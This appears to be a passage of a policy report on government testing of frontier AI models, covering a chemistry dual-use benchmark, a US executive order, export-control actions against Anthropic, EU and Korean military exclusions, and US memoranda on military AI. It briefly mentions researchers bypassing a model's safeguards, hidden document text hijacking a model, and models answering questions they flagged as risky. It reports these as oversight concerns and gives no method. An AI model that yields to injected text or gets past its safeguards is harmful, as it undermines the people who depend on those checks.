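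DualChem's questions are ambiguous, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise from their wording. The questions cover subjects such as designing molecules, carrying out a synthesis and managing chemical information. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could produce a useful or harmful material. Experts put the questions together, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

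Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the 600-question test. A typical model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%.

How worrying those scores are depends on the task and the user. If a project needs five correct answers in a row and a model's mistakes are independent, a model that is right 67% of the time would get all five right in about 13.5% of attempts (0.67⁵), and one that is right half the time would do so in about 3%. Real mistakes are not independent, and a user can ask again or check an answer elsewhere. But a skilled chemist would spot many of the errors and could still get substantial help from the model, while a novice might act on them and waste a month.

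Scale also wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. Accuracy scores can't settle that without controlled studies like the British institute's.

Scale found that the models' severity ratings for each question's dual-use risk differed significantly from those of human experts. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered it.

That is not always a fault. Chemists ask dual-use questions every day for good reasons, and a model that refused all of them would be useless in a laboratory. It matters which questions a model refuses. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 flagged questions. One refuses the 20 with the highest risk and least benefit, and the other refuses 20 at random. Both have the same refusal rate, but the first gives better protection against misuse. Scale's researchers expected refusals to rise as risk went up and benefit went down,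 but according to Sehwag, "we actually don't see this dependency".

Scale hopes to repeat the exercise in other fields and has a commercial reason to say that governments need many such tests. Because the questions are private, outside chemists can't inspect them.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking hacking abilities. In the order's first section, he praises the AI industry and promises not to burden it with regulation, but accepts that advanced AI raises new national security questions.

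In Section 2, Trump gives officials 30 days to prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems, the Pentagon's networks and civilian agencies. CISA must help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including access to advanced models where appropriate. The Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, must set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. AI models can now find flaws faster than engineers can fix them, so the clearinghouse is supposed to stop different teams from scanning for the same flaws, confirm which ones are real and decide which to patch first. Companies can choose whether to take part. Ropes & Gray's lawyers warn that a court could later order the release of what a company had shared.

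In Section 3, Trump assigns the work on new models to the Treasury Secretary, the head of the Pentagon acting through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through CISA. They must consult several others, including the Secretary of Commerce acting through NIST's director. So the government's main team for testing frontier models works for an official whom the three leads only have to consult.

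Under clause 3(a) the lead departments must build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director making that decision. Trump says the director should consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon about it, but he names nobody from Commerce. Commerce therefore has a say in designing the process but isn't guaranteed one in setting the threshold.

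Ropes & Gray calls this a significant choice because it puts an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial products. It also sees practical problems. A developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross a secret threshold. The public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. A foreign company may hesitate to hand its best model to an American spy agency, or its own government may object.

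There are good reasons for choosing the NSA. Its staff know how real attackers break into well-defended networks, and much of that knowledge is secret. A public benchmark would reveal which kinds of attack the government worries about most. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so early access to a model that is exceptionally good at hacking would be useful to it for more than testing. Trump requires the framework to include rules on protection, use and nondisclosure when the government receives a model. Those rules should settle whether the NSA may use a model in its own operations while reviewing it.

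Clause 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's access period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

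Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from the targeting example, wants to give it to a few banks and power companies on 31 May and to everyone else in July. Under the framework it could open Larch to government testers from 1 May, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to the banks and power companies, not from the public release. If the testers found that Larch could take over a power station's control system, they could ask for better safeguards or more time. The developer could refuse and still release Larch on schedule without breaking the order.

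Clause 3(c), the disclaimer about compulsory licensing, covers only what officials may do under "this section". It does not limit their powers under other laws.

Section 3 covers only cyber abilities. A model that was very good at designing nerve agents but poor at hacking could therefore fall below the NSA's threshold, and CAISI's own agreements would remain the main route for testing it. The section also does not govern how American forces use a model.

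| | CAISSI's developer agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director setting the threshold |
| What they assess | Abilities and risks that affect national security | Advanced cyber abilities |
| When they get access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
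| Known participants | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | No official list |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

### What was in place after the deadline

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said it had been ready on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft but had not yet seen the details of the final version, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

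Officials met companies at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the document they went through as a current draft, so it may not have been quite as final as the White House suggested.

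The administration had no plans to publish the framework. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only companies in the process would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Trump had ordered secrecy for the benchmarks but not for the framework, and policymakers had expected to read it. Nolan reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy. They had to decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its rules. Allied governments also did not know whether they could count as trusted partners.

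On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme but that its deputy director would not say which companies had joined. Access to all models would go well beyond the order, which provides for access only to models above the threshold.

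The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained secret on 13 October, when the policy analyst Adam Conner discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He could not establish which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it or whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments.

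The government met its deadline in the sense that a document existed and the NSA had a part in carrying it out. It is unclear whether testing under the framework differs much from what CAISI was already doing. Semafor had heard that it would mirror the existing evaluations, in which case the main change would be who runs the tests and who sees the results.

In September, Trump asked leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and do "tremendous self-policing", but he didn't explain how anyone would check that they did. After meeting their leaders, he announced a Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and the public. Neither the pact nor the force gave CAISSI any new authority.

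### How Commerce shut off a model anyway

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing power, another part of the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its new model Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

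The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". The government never publicly identified a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell which side had the better case.

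Fable 5 returned after 19 days. Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government had negotiated these terms in private.

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the limited release instead of the open launch the company had planned. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider release.

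Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that such a system is voluntary "in name only", because every developer now knows what can happen to a company that refuses. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but the facts largely support Conner here. OpenAI delayed a product because officials asked it to, and waited for their approval. It is less certain that this amounts to a system, because two cases within a month, handled differently, look more like improvisation. Under a licensing regime, companies would at least know what they had to do to get a licence.

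The episode was awkward for CAISI. It had a testing agreement with Anthropic, and its parent department had the power to restrict the company's model, but no public procedure connected the agreement to that power. The bureau did not have to ask CAISI whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals, which was the main point in dispute.

### Proposals to give the institute legal standing

The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress connect the agencies by defining each one's job in statute. CAISI would lead on safety reviews, CISA would supply information about threats, and the export-control bureau could restrict a model only if CAISI had made a written finding. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

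In June 2026 OpenAI also proposed strengthening CAISI by making it the government's leading body for evaluating frontier models and measuring how far AI systems are improving themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the same package, Congress would turn several state AI laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Third Way would go further and bar the release of any model that failed a compulsory review.

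Two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, deal with parts of the problem, and Conner calls them early attempts. He thinks any law that lets a president restrict a model should require disclosure and allow companies to challenge the decision in court.

Giving the institute more power could reduce its access to models. Developers hand over unreleased models that lack safeguards partly because CAISI can't use what it finds against them. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing if a bad result could take a product off the market, so it advises against basing the threshold for a review on what they volunteer. Compulsory access would solve that problem, but only Congress could require it.

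## Institutes in other countries, and whether any should work on defence

The EU's AI Act compels developers to open their models to regulators, whereas Congress has not required American developers to open theirs to CAISI. The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose models under the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No national safety institute has comparable powers, but the Act gives the office no authority over military AI.

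South Korea's AI law also leaves out defence. Japan, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia gave their institutes civilian tasks, with little or no mention of the armed forces. France put its institute close to the officials who coordinate national security.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "placed on the market, put into service, or used with or without modification" if this is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted from *Article 2*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act). The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Because it applies only "where and in so far" as a system meets these conditions, the same software can be exempt for one use and still be subject to the Act for another.

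*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two reasons for excluding military AI. (A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law.) One reason is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. The other is that public international law is a better framework for military AI. International law restrains armies, and many states have a treaty duty to review new weapons. But it provides no inspectorate to check those reviews, and no body with the AI Office's power to demand a developer's test results.

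### When a system changes hands

The exclusion is harder to apply when a system moves between civilian and military users. Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, sells it to European companies. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that Larch poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

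A contractor now adapts Larch to propose targets and sells the result only to a European army. The Act does not apply to this product, regardless of how much the contractor changed. The AI Office can still investigate the ordinary version of Larch, and if it makes the developer fix a flaw, the army may get the fix in its next update. The office can't ask which refusals the contractor removed or how often the adapted version mistakes a clinic for a barracks.

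If the contractor sold the army's drone-video software to a port that wanted to spot intruders, the purpose would no longer be exclusively military, so the Act would apply to the port's use. Under the recital (also available as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*), whoever moves a military system to a civilian purpose must make sure it complies, even if the change is temporary. If an army lent the software to a rescue service after a flood, the Act would, in principle, apply until the rescue ended. If the Act required documents about the training data, the port might have trouble getting them, because the contractor trained the software on classified footage.

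The Act applies from the start to a product that a company sells to both armies and civilians, although an army can still use the product for military purposes without following the Act. A contractor that wants civilian customers therefore has a reason to build to the civilian standard. Cheverton (2025) examines effects like this in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* and urges national security officials to engage with civilian rule-making instead of assuming that an exemption means the rules won't affect them.

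Police work may cause more disputes than either of Larch's moves. An intelligence agency that scans faces at a railway station to find a foreign spy can claim a national security purpose, which the Act excludes. Police who use the same cameras to find a violent offender are protecting public security, which the Act covers. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, warns that the two purposes are hard to separate in practice and that the Act fails to deal with the difficulty. This may be partly because negotiators added the exclusion in the final stages of their talks.

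### South Korea's exclusion and the bill to fill it

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 excludes AI "used solely for national defense or national security purposes" from the Act's scope, as the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises it in English. The ministry pointed out that the EU had made a similar exception.

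"Solely" has much the same effect as "exclusively" in the European text. The Act would not cover a version of Larch that only the Korean army uses. It would cover the ordinary Larch, whose developer could have extra safety duties if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. If the contractor sold the army's software to the police to identify suspects by their faces, the Act would apply in full, because that use is on its list of "high-impact" AI. The list, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), also includes uses in drinking water and school assessment, but no military uses.

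The Korean government has more control than the European Commission over which tasks count as defence and national security, because a presidential decree defines them and the president can change a decree without a vote in the National Assembly. Government bodies are not automatically exempt. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the law counts national institutions among the "AI business operators" it regulates, so an agency has to show that its purpose qualifies for exemption.

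Korean campaigners objected to the exception before the Act came into force. A report on AI in Korea by APC (2025), an international network of digital-rights groups, says that legislators added the exception at the request of the National Intelligence Service. The report describes the service's history of human rights violations and political interference, and the army's part in the martial law that President Yoon briefly declared in December 2024. The government answered that separate legislation should cover defence. APC replied that nobody knew when that legislation would come, and that the Basic Act could have applied to defence in the meantime.

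APC was right about the wait. Five days after the Basic Act took effect, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party introduced a bill on defence AI. They wrote that Korea had no separate legal basis for regulating how the military develops and operates AI and manages its safety (MLex, *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea*, 2026). In September the president's AI strategy committee promised to support the bill's quick passage and an AI model built specially for defence (Park, *National AI Strategy Committee to Deliver on AI Security and Defence AI*, 2026). In October the defence ministry still hoped for a law by the end of the year.

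The ministry began building up its use of AI before the law was in place. Lee (2026) reported in *Defence Ministry Steps Up Nuclear Submarine Law and US Talks* that it had created an AI planning bureau and an assistant minister's post. It was also opening secure zones at five sites, where the armed forces and private companies can work with military data. These steps put buyers, data and suppliers in place before the Assembly has decided who must test the results.

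The same ministry report to the Assembly proposed giving soldiers an explicit legal basis for refusing unlawful orders, as a safeguard against another illegal declaration of martial law. Although the proposal is not about AI, it might give an officer firmer grounds to refuse an order to approve every strike a program suggested without checking any of them. It would help only if the order was unlawful, which a junior officer may find hard to judge in the few minutes available.

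### The Korean institute

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of a government-funded electronics research centre. It is now covered by Article 12 of the Basic Act, in the text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which gives it a stronger legal basis than its British and American counterparts have. This protection is limited because, under the law as APC describes it, the science minister "may" operate an institute and so is not required to.

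The minister, not the institute, holds the enforcement powers. He can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them. For a frontier developer, the order matters much more than the fine for ignoring it, which is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry planned to give companies at least a year's grace before imposing any fines.

*AI Gets a 'Stress Test' Too* (Jung, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the institute was building a national system for evaluating AI safety. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, seems most concerned with ordinary users. In an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *AI Risk Is Only Beginning*, he argued that a state that has announced a move to an AI society must give citizens somewhere to take their worries about it. He also warned that AI can harm people who have never used it.

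A lack of money will limit what he can do. Next year's science ministry budget includes less than 30 billion won for AI safety and trust and more than 6 trillion won, 224 times as much, for AI performance and infrastructure. A ruling-party lawmaker obtained these figures, which Park (2026) published in *AI Breaches and Hacking Continue*. The institute would have to share the safety and trust money with other safety programmes.

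Kim Sung-won, an opposition lawmaker, has proposed a bill that would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. It was one of nine proposals to amend Korea's Basic Act within about six weeks, Ahn (2026) reported in *From High-Risk AI Management to Looser Labelling*. The bill would make national security a reason to control dangerous models under the civilian law, but it would not act as a check on the Korean army.

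### Institutes with civilian tasks

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, inside a government agency that promotes information technology. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* places it in the first wave, just after Britain and the United States. The defence ministry is one of about ten government bodies on the institute's liaison council. Membership lets the ministry hear about the institute's work but does not require it to submit its own systems for testing.

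Japan's 2025 AI law gives the country's AI safety institute little leverage. The law relies on encouragement. In the English version on Japanese Law Translation, universities and research bodies are to "endeavor positively" to develop AI, spread their results and train people. A Japanese developer that refused to cooperate with the institute would face pressure from officials, but not a fine of the kind Korea can impose.

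Singapore named an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute in May 2024. Canada launched its own that November, with CA$50 million over five years and a research programme that includes AI in legal systems. India announced an institute in January 2025 and chose to spread the work across universities and other partners. Australia followed in November 2025. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned briefing, describes the Indian institute as still in development and the Australian one as at an early stage. The briefing should be read with some caution, because it gives the Korean institute an implausibly small budget of 10 to 20 million won a year, barely enough to employ a part-time assistant.

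| Body | Started | Home | Position on defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Law excludes exclusively military uses |
| South Korea | November 2024 | State electronics research centre | Law excludes AI solely for defence |
| Japan | February 2024 | State IT promotion agency | Civilian tasks; defence ministry on liaison council |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Civilian tasks |
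| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | Civilian tasks |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI, a government programme | Civilian tasks |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | Civilian tasks |
| France | January 2025 | Partnership under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | National security purpose; no known approval role |

None of these five governments has announced that its institute will approve or stop military systems. But a civilian remit is easier to change than a statute. A minister who wanted the Australian or Canadian institute to help the armed forces could probably arrange it with an instruction and some money, much as the British government changed UK AISI's priorities when it renamed the institute. Even the European and Korean exclusions, which free military systems from legal duties, do not forbid civilian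 experts to advise an army.

### France's institute and the security state

France inaugurated its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. Its four members are the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE), the computer science institute Inria, the national cyber security agency (ANSSI) and a government team that analyses digital platforms (PEReN). LNE (2025) describes INESIA's purpose as ensuring national security in AI and building public trust. LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems.

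The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) steers INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. SGDSN coordinates security policy for the prime minister and is ANSSI's parent body. The French Sénat put SGDSN's 2026 budget at €318 million, up €23 million, but that figure covers the whole secretariat and does not show INESIA's share. INESIA is a partnership of four existing organisations, so its experts remain employees of those organisations.

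INESIA is not in charge of military AI, despite the word "defence" in the secretariat's name. SGDSN works for the prime minister, while the armed forces ministry has its own AI agency. In June 2026 that ministry declared defence AI an "essential security interest", citing the need to be ready for a high-intensity conflict by 2030 (Ministère des Armées, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). The phrase has legal weight because the EU treaties let a member state depart from ordinary market rules to protect such interests in the arms trade. The designation therefore suggests more national control over who supplies French military AI, but it does not give INESIA a role in testing it.

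### What a defence role could mean

People who argue about whether an institute should "work on defence" often mean different jobs. British and American institutes already borrow military scientists to test civilian models. An institute could also teach military testers its methods. A much bigger step would be to test an army's own targeting software and help decide whether commanders may use it.

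Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. When the British institute announced its new name and its partnership with Dstl, she took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. Ministers described a narrower role for Dstl, which was to help assess the dangerous scientific abilities of civilian models. But her warning applies to any institute that does start working on the use of frontier AI in defence.

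Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the risks of military AI. She warned that frontier models have built-in weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and that an adversary may be able to extract the sensitive data they were trained on. If an army trained Larch on its old target files, for example, an enemy who captured a laptop running it might work out which sites the army had been watching.

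She feared that superficial checks would give such systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She called for "independent safety critical evaluation", the kind engineers apply to aircraft or nuclear plants, and wanted it "insulated from industry partnerships".

One objection is that insulation reduces access. UK AISI sees unreleased models because companies choose to share them, and an evaluator that kept its distance might be limited to testing what it could buy. This objection is good on the civilian side but weaker in defence, because an army is a customer and can make access for an independent tester a condition of the contract. Khlaaf's demand may therefore be easier to meet for Larch's targeting software than for Larch itself.

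Even if armies will buy these systems anyway, whether a partial test is better than none depends on how people use the result. The test helps if it finds a fault, but does harm if a senior official skips a fuller test because of it. A project team that has to rate its own residual risk would be tempted to treat a clean result from a respected institute as a safety certificate, even if the institute had tested only for chemical knowledge.

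### The arguments in favour

The oldest argument for government testing is that some tests require classified information. In its founding paper for the British institute, the UK government added that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency. Both arguments support testing by the state, but they don't establish that a safety institute should be the body that tests weapons. Dstl and the TRAINS taskforce show that an institute can draw on classified knowledge while testing only civilian models. For targeting software, the armed forces already have the relevant secrets, such as how an enemy hides its launchers and what the army's own sensors miss.

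A more practical reason for an institute to work on defence is the shortage of experts, which British defence officials have already reported. A government that can hire only a few dozen good evaluators will not want two teams competing for them. But the shortage is also a reason to keep the defence role narrow. If a 30-person institute lent six people to a targeting project for a year, it would lose a fifth of its staff while several new frontier models came out. Korea's safety budget is too small to allow that. Training military buyers, as Cooke proposed for Britain, takes far less of the institute's time, because one course can improve dozens of purchases.

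Supporters also point out that armies and civilians increasingly use the same models. If an institute discovers that hidden text in a document can take control of Larch, the army needs to know, whatever the AI Act covers. It also needs to know if training data can be extracted from the model, the problem Khlaaf raises. This overlap is the best of the three arguments, but it applies only to the shared model, not to the army's sensors, target files or officers. It therefore supports a public rule requiring institutes to pass on their findings and military buyers to ask for them. Neither Britain nor the United States has such a rule.

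### The arguments against

Opponents of military work expect it to make an institute more secretive. The institute would certainly have to classify results about the army's own weaknesses, and outsiders could no longer judge the quality of its work from what it published. But the American institute, CAISI, stopped publishing its evaluations even though it has a civilian remit and has never taken charge of a military system. Keeping out of defence doesn't give an institute the protected right to publish that it needs to stay open.

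The effect on trust depends on the developer. American developers do not seem to mind military connections much, as five of the largest have agreements with an institute that chairs a taskforce including the Pentagon and the NSA, though they also have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the government. A Chinese or European company would have more reason to worry that American intelligence agencies might obtain its unreleased model.

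Korea is the hardest case for public trust. The director of its institute wants citizens to bring him their worries, but people who feared surveillance might stop reporting problems if the institute also worked with the intelligence service and an army that many Koreans associate with martial law. The French institute has been linked to SGDSN from the beginning and has never presented itself as separate from national security. A defence connection may therefore be less of a shock there, though this is no evidence that the public trusts the institute.

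Trust between states matters most for the EU. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and some would see an AI Office that inspected their military software as a threat to that arrangement. They might respond by cooperating less on civilian models too. A military role for the AI Office is therefore unrealistic without a political agreement that no government is close to. This objection does not apply to a national institute working with its own army.

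The last and most serious objection is that a military organisation that finds a dangerous ability may want to use it and keep quiet. An evaluator should tell the developer, who can then restrict the ability. Suppose testers discover that Larch can find a flaw in the radio link of a common drone used by hospitals, farmers and a hostile army. Reporting the flaw would let the manufacturer fix it for everyone, but keeping it secret would let the testers' own forces bring down enemy drones until somebody else found it.

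The NSA faces this conflict directly because it both defends networks and breaks into foreign ones. France reduces the conflict by having ANSSI defend networks and leaving attacks to the armed forces and the foreign intelligence service. INESIA can therefore draw on secret expertise without relying on an agency that exploits unrepaired flaws. SGDSN still coordinates policy across France's security bodies, and a prime minister could overrule ANSSI. But an official would have to make that choice openly within government, instead of one agency deciding privately.

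The conflict is much weaker when the institute examines the army's own software. An army gains nothing from targeting software that mistakes clinics for barracks, and its commanders should want to know about such errors. The danger is pressure to approve a system that commanders need quickly, so Khlaaf's demand for independence matters more than whether the evaluator is civilian or military. An institute could avoid most of that pressure if it limited itself to sharing its findings and training military testers. An independent body would then have to test the complete system, and it would need access to the sensors, the data and the officers, as well as the authority to delay a purchase. Korean lawmakers have the most immediate opportunity to grant that authority, because their defence AI bill is not yet law.

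## The US presidential memorandums on military AI of 2024 and 2026

American presidents have twice used a memorandum to decide who tests the AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use. Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Donald Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409 on the cyber abilities of new models. NSM-25 gave the civilian institute in the Commerce Department many tasks, though not testing the armed forces' own systems, and NSPM-11 leaves the institute out.

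### What Biden asked of the institute

Biden had ordered the memorandum a year earlier, in his executive order on AI. It ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the government's main point of contact for companies willing to submit frontier models for testing. The institute would lead the unclassified tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. Where appropriate, its staff would also look for discrimination and risks to privacy and free expression.

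The institute had 180 days to test at least two models before their release, write guidance for developers, and develop or recommend benchmarks for general skills such as mathematics and coding. It had to send the president its first annual report within 270 days, covering what the tests had found, whether the fixes had worked and how good the tests were. If any agency decided that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute would pass the warning to the developer. Other agencies that tested models had to send the institute their results within 30 days.

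Biden left office 88 days after signing, so all of these deadlines fell to his successor. The 180 days ran out in April 2025.

Biden also left the job of evaluating AI for the government's own national security use to the agencies considering that use, and did not make the institute responsible for it. An army that wanted Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, to propose targets would have had to test it for that job without relying on the institute.

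### Who ran the classified tests

Biden's memorandum assigned classified testing to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department was responsible for testing for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. It had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised material. A model that does poorly on questions about bomb design may do much better after fine-tuning on physics papers.

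The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to plan classified chemical and biological tests of AI models, in consultation with the Pentagon. Biden told them to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. A foreign intelligence service could suspect a weapons programme if it learned that a secret American laboratory was asking an AI to design a pathogen.

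### Banned and high-impact uses

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the rules for the government's own use of AI in national security systems. These are the computer systems that handle military, intelligence and similarly sensitive work.

The framework banned nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their legal rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion. They could not use biometric data alone to infer a person's religion, sexual orientation or politics, and they needed a lawful and justified reason to infer emotions. AI could not make the final decision on a person's immigration status. An agency could not circulate intelligence analysis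 based solely on AI output unless it warned readers of this.

The last two bans concerned the use of force. Agencies could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorously testing the system and having trained staff oversee the estimates.

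Some of these bans added little to existing law because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The ban on casualty estimates was useful, although it was really a condition. If Larch reported that a building was empty, the army would have needed evidence that Larch could tell an empty building from one where people were sleeping.

High-impact uses were legal but required extra precautions. The framework's non-exhaustive list included using biometrics alone to track people in real time for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that could rewrite its own code without human oversight. A use also counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, rights or national security.

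Proposing buildings to strike was not among the examples, but it easily fits that general definition. The framework could therefore cover a targeting program that fell outside the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 because it was not part of a weapon. When Trump rescinded the framework, he removed the rules that had covered such programs.

### The precautions, and how to skip them

Agencies had to follow twelve minimum practices before using high-impact AI. For Larch, a project team would have written down the expected benefits and risks and shown that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the developer would not share its training data, the team would have had to get an adequate description of the data. The team would have tested Larch in realistic conditions and, where practicable, had someone outside the project evaluate it. It would also have trained the officers at the screen,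 including on how to resist automation bias. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the army was not supposed to use the system.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to decide in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties, seriously damage national security, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could not delegate the decision, and had to inform the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days.

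The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were each supposed to publish their total number of waivers every year, along with the number still active. The Pentagon's figures would not have shown whether any waiver covered targeting software or which tests the department had skipped. But if its total had risen from five to 40 in a year, members of Congress would have had reason to ask for those details.

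Agencies had 180 days to start following the practices, so this deadline also fell in April 2025, under Trump. The framework gave outsiders no right to enforce it in court. The framework is therefore better evidence of what Biden's White House wanted than of what the Pentagon did.

### Trump's four pillars

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Adoption is the first of Trump's four "pillars". He tells agencies to find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

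The second pillar is adaptation. Agencies should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, large and small. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customise one or develop their own. They should share the result with other agencies where possible.

Under assurance, the third pillar, AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, terms the White House defines in the memorandum. Larch would be reliable if it found missile launchers in the conditions it was built for, and robust if it still performed well in fog or among unfamiliar decoys. It would be steerable if the army could shape its internal behaviour so that it pursued the objectives it was given, and controllable if staff could monitor it and correct it when something went wrong. Trump requires rigorous testing but sets no pass mark, so a project team can't learn from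 the memorandum how many clinics Larch could misidentify and still pass.

The fourth pillar, accountability, contains the memorandum's prohibitions. The national security agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias", or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for these obligations at every level. Trump's memorandum does not mention casualty estimates or nuclear weapons, so the public ban that Biden's officials wrote on automating a nuclear launch is no longer in place. The omission does not authorise anyone to automate a launch, and other rules may still forbid it.

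### Vendors, contracts and a different kind of waiver

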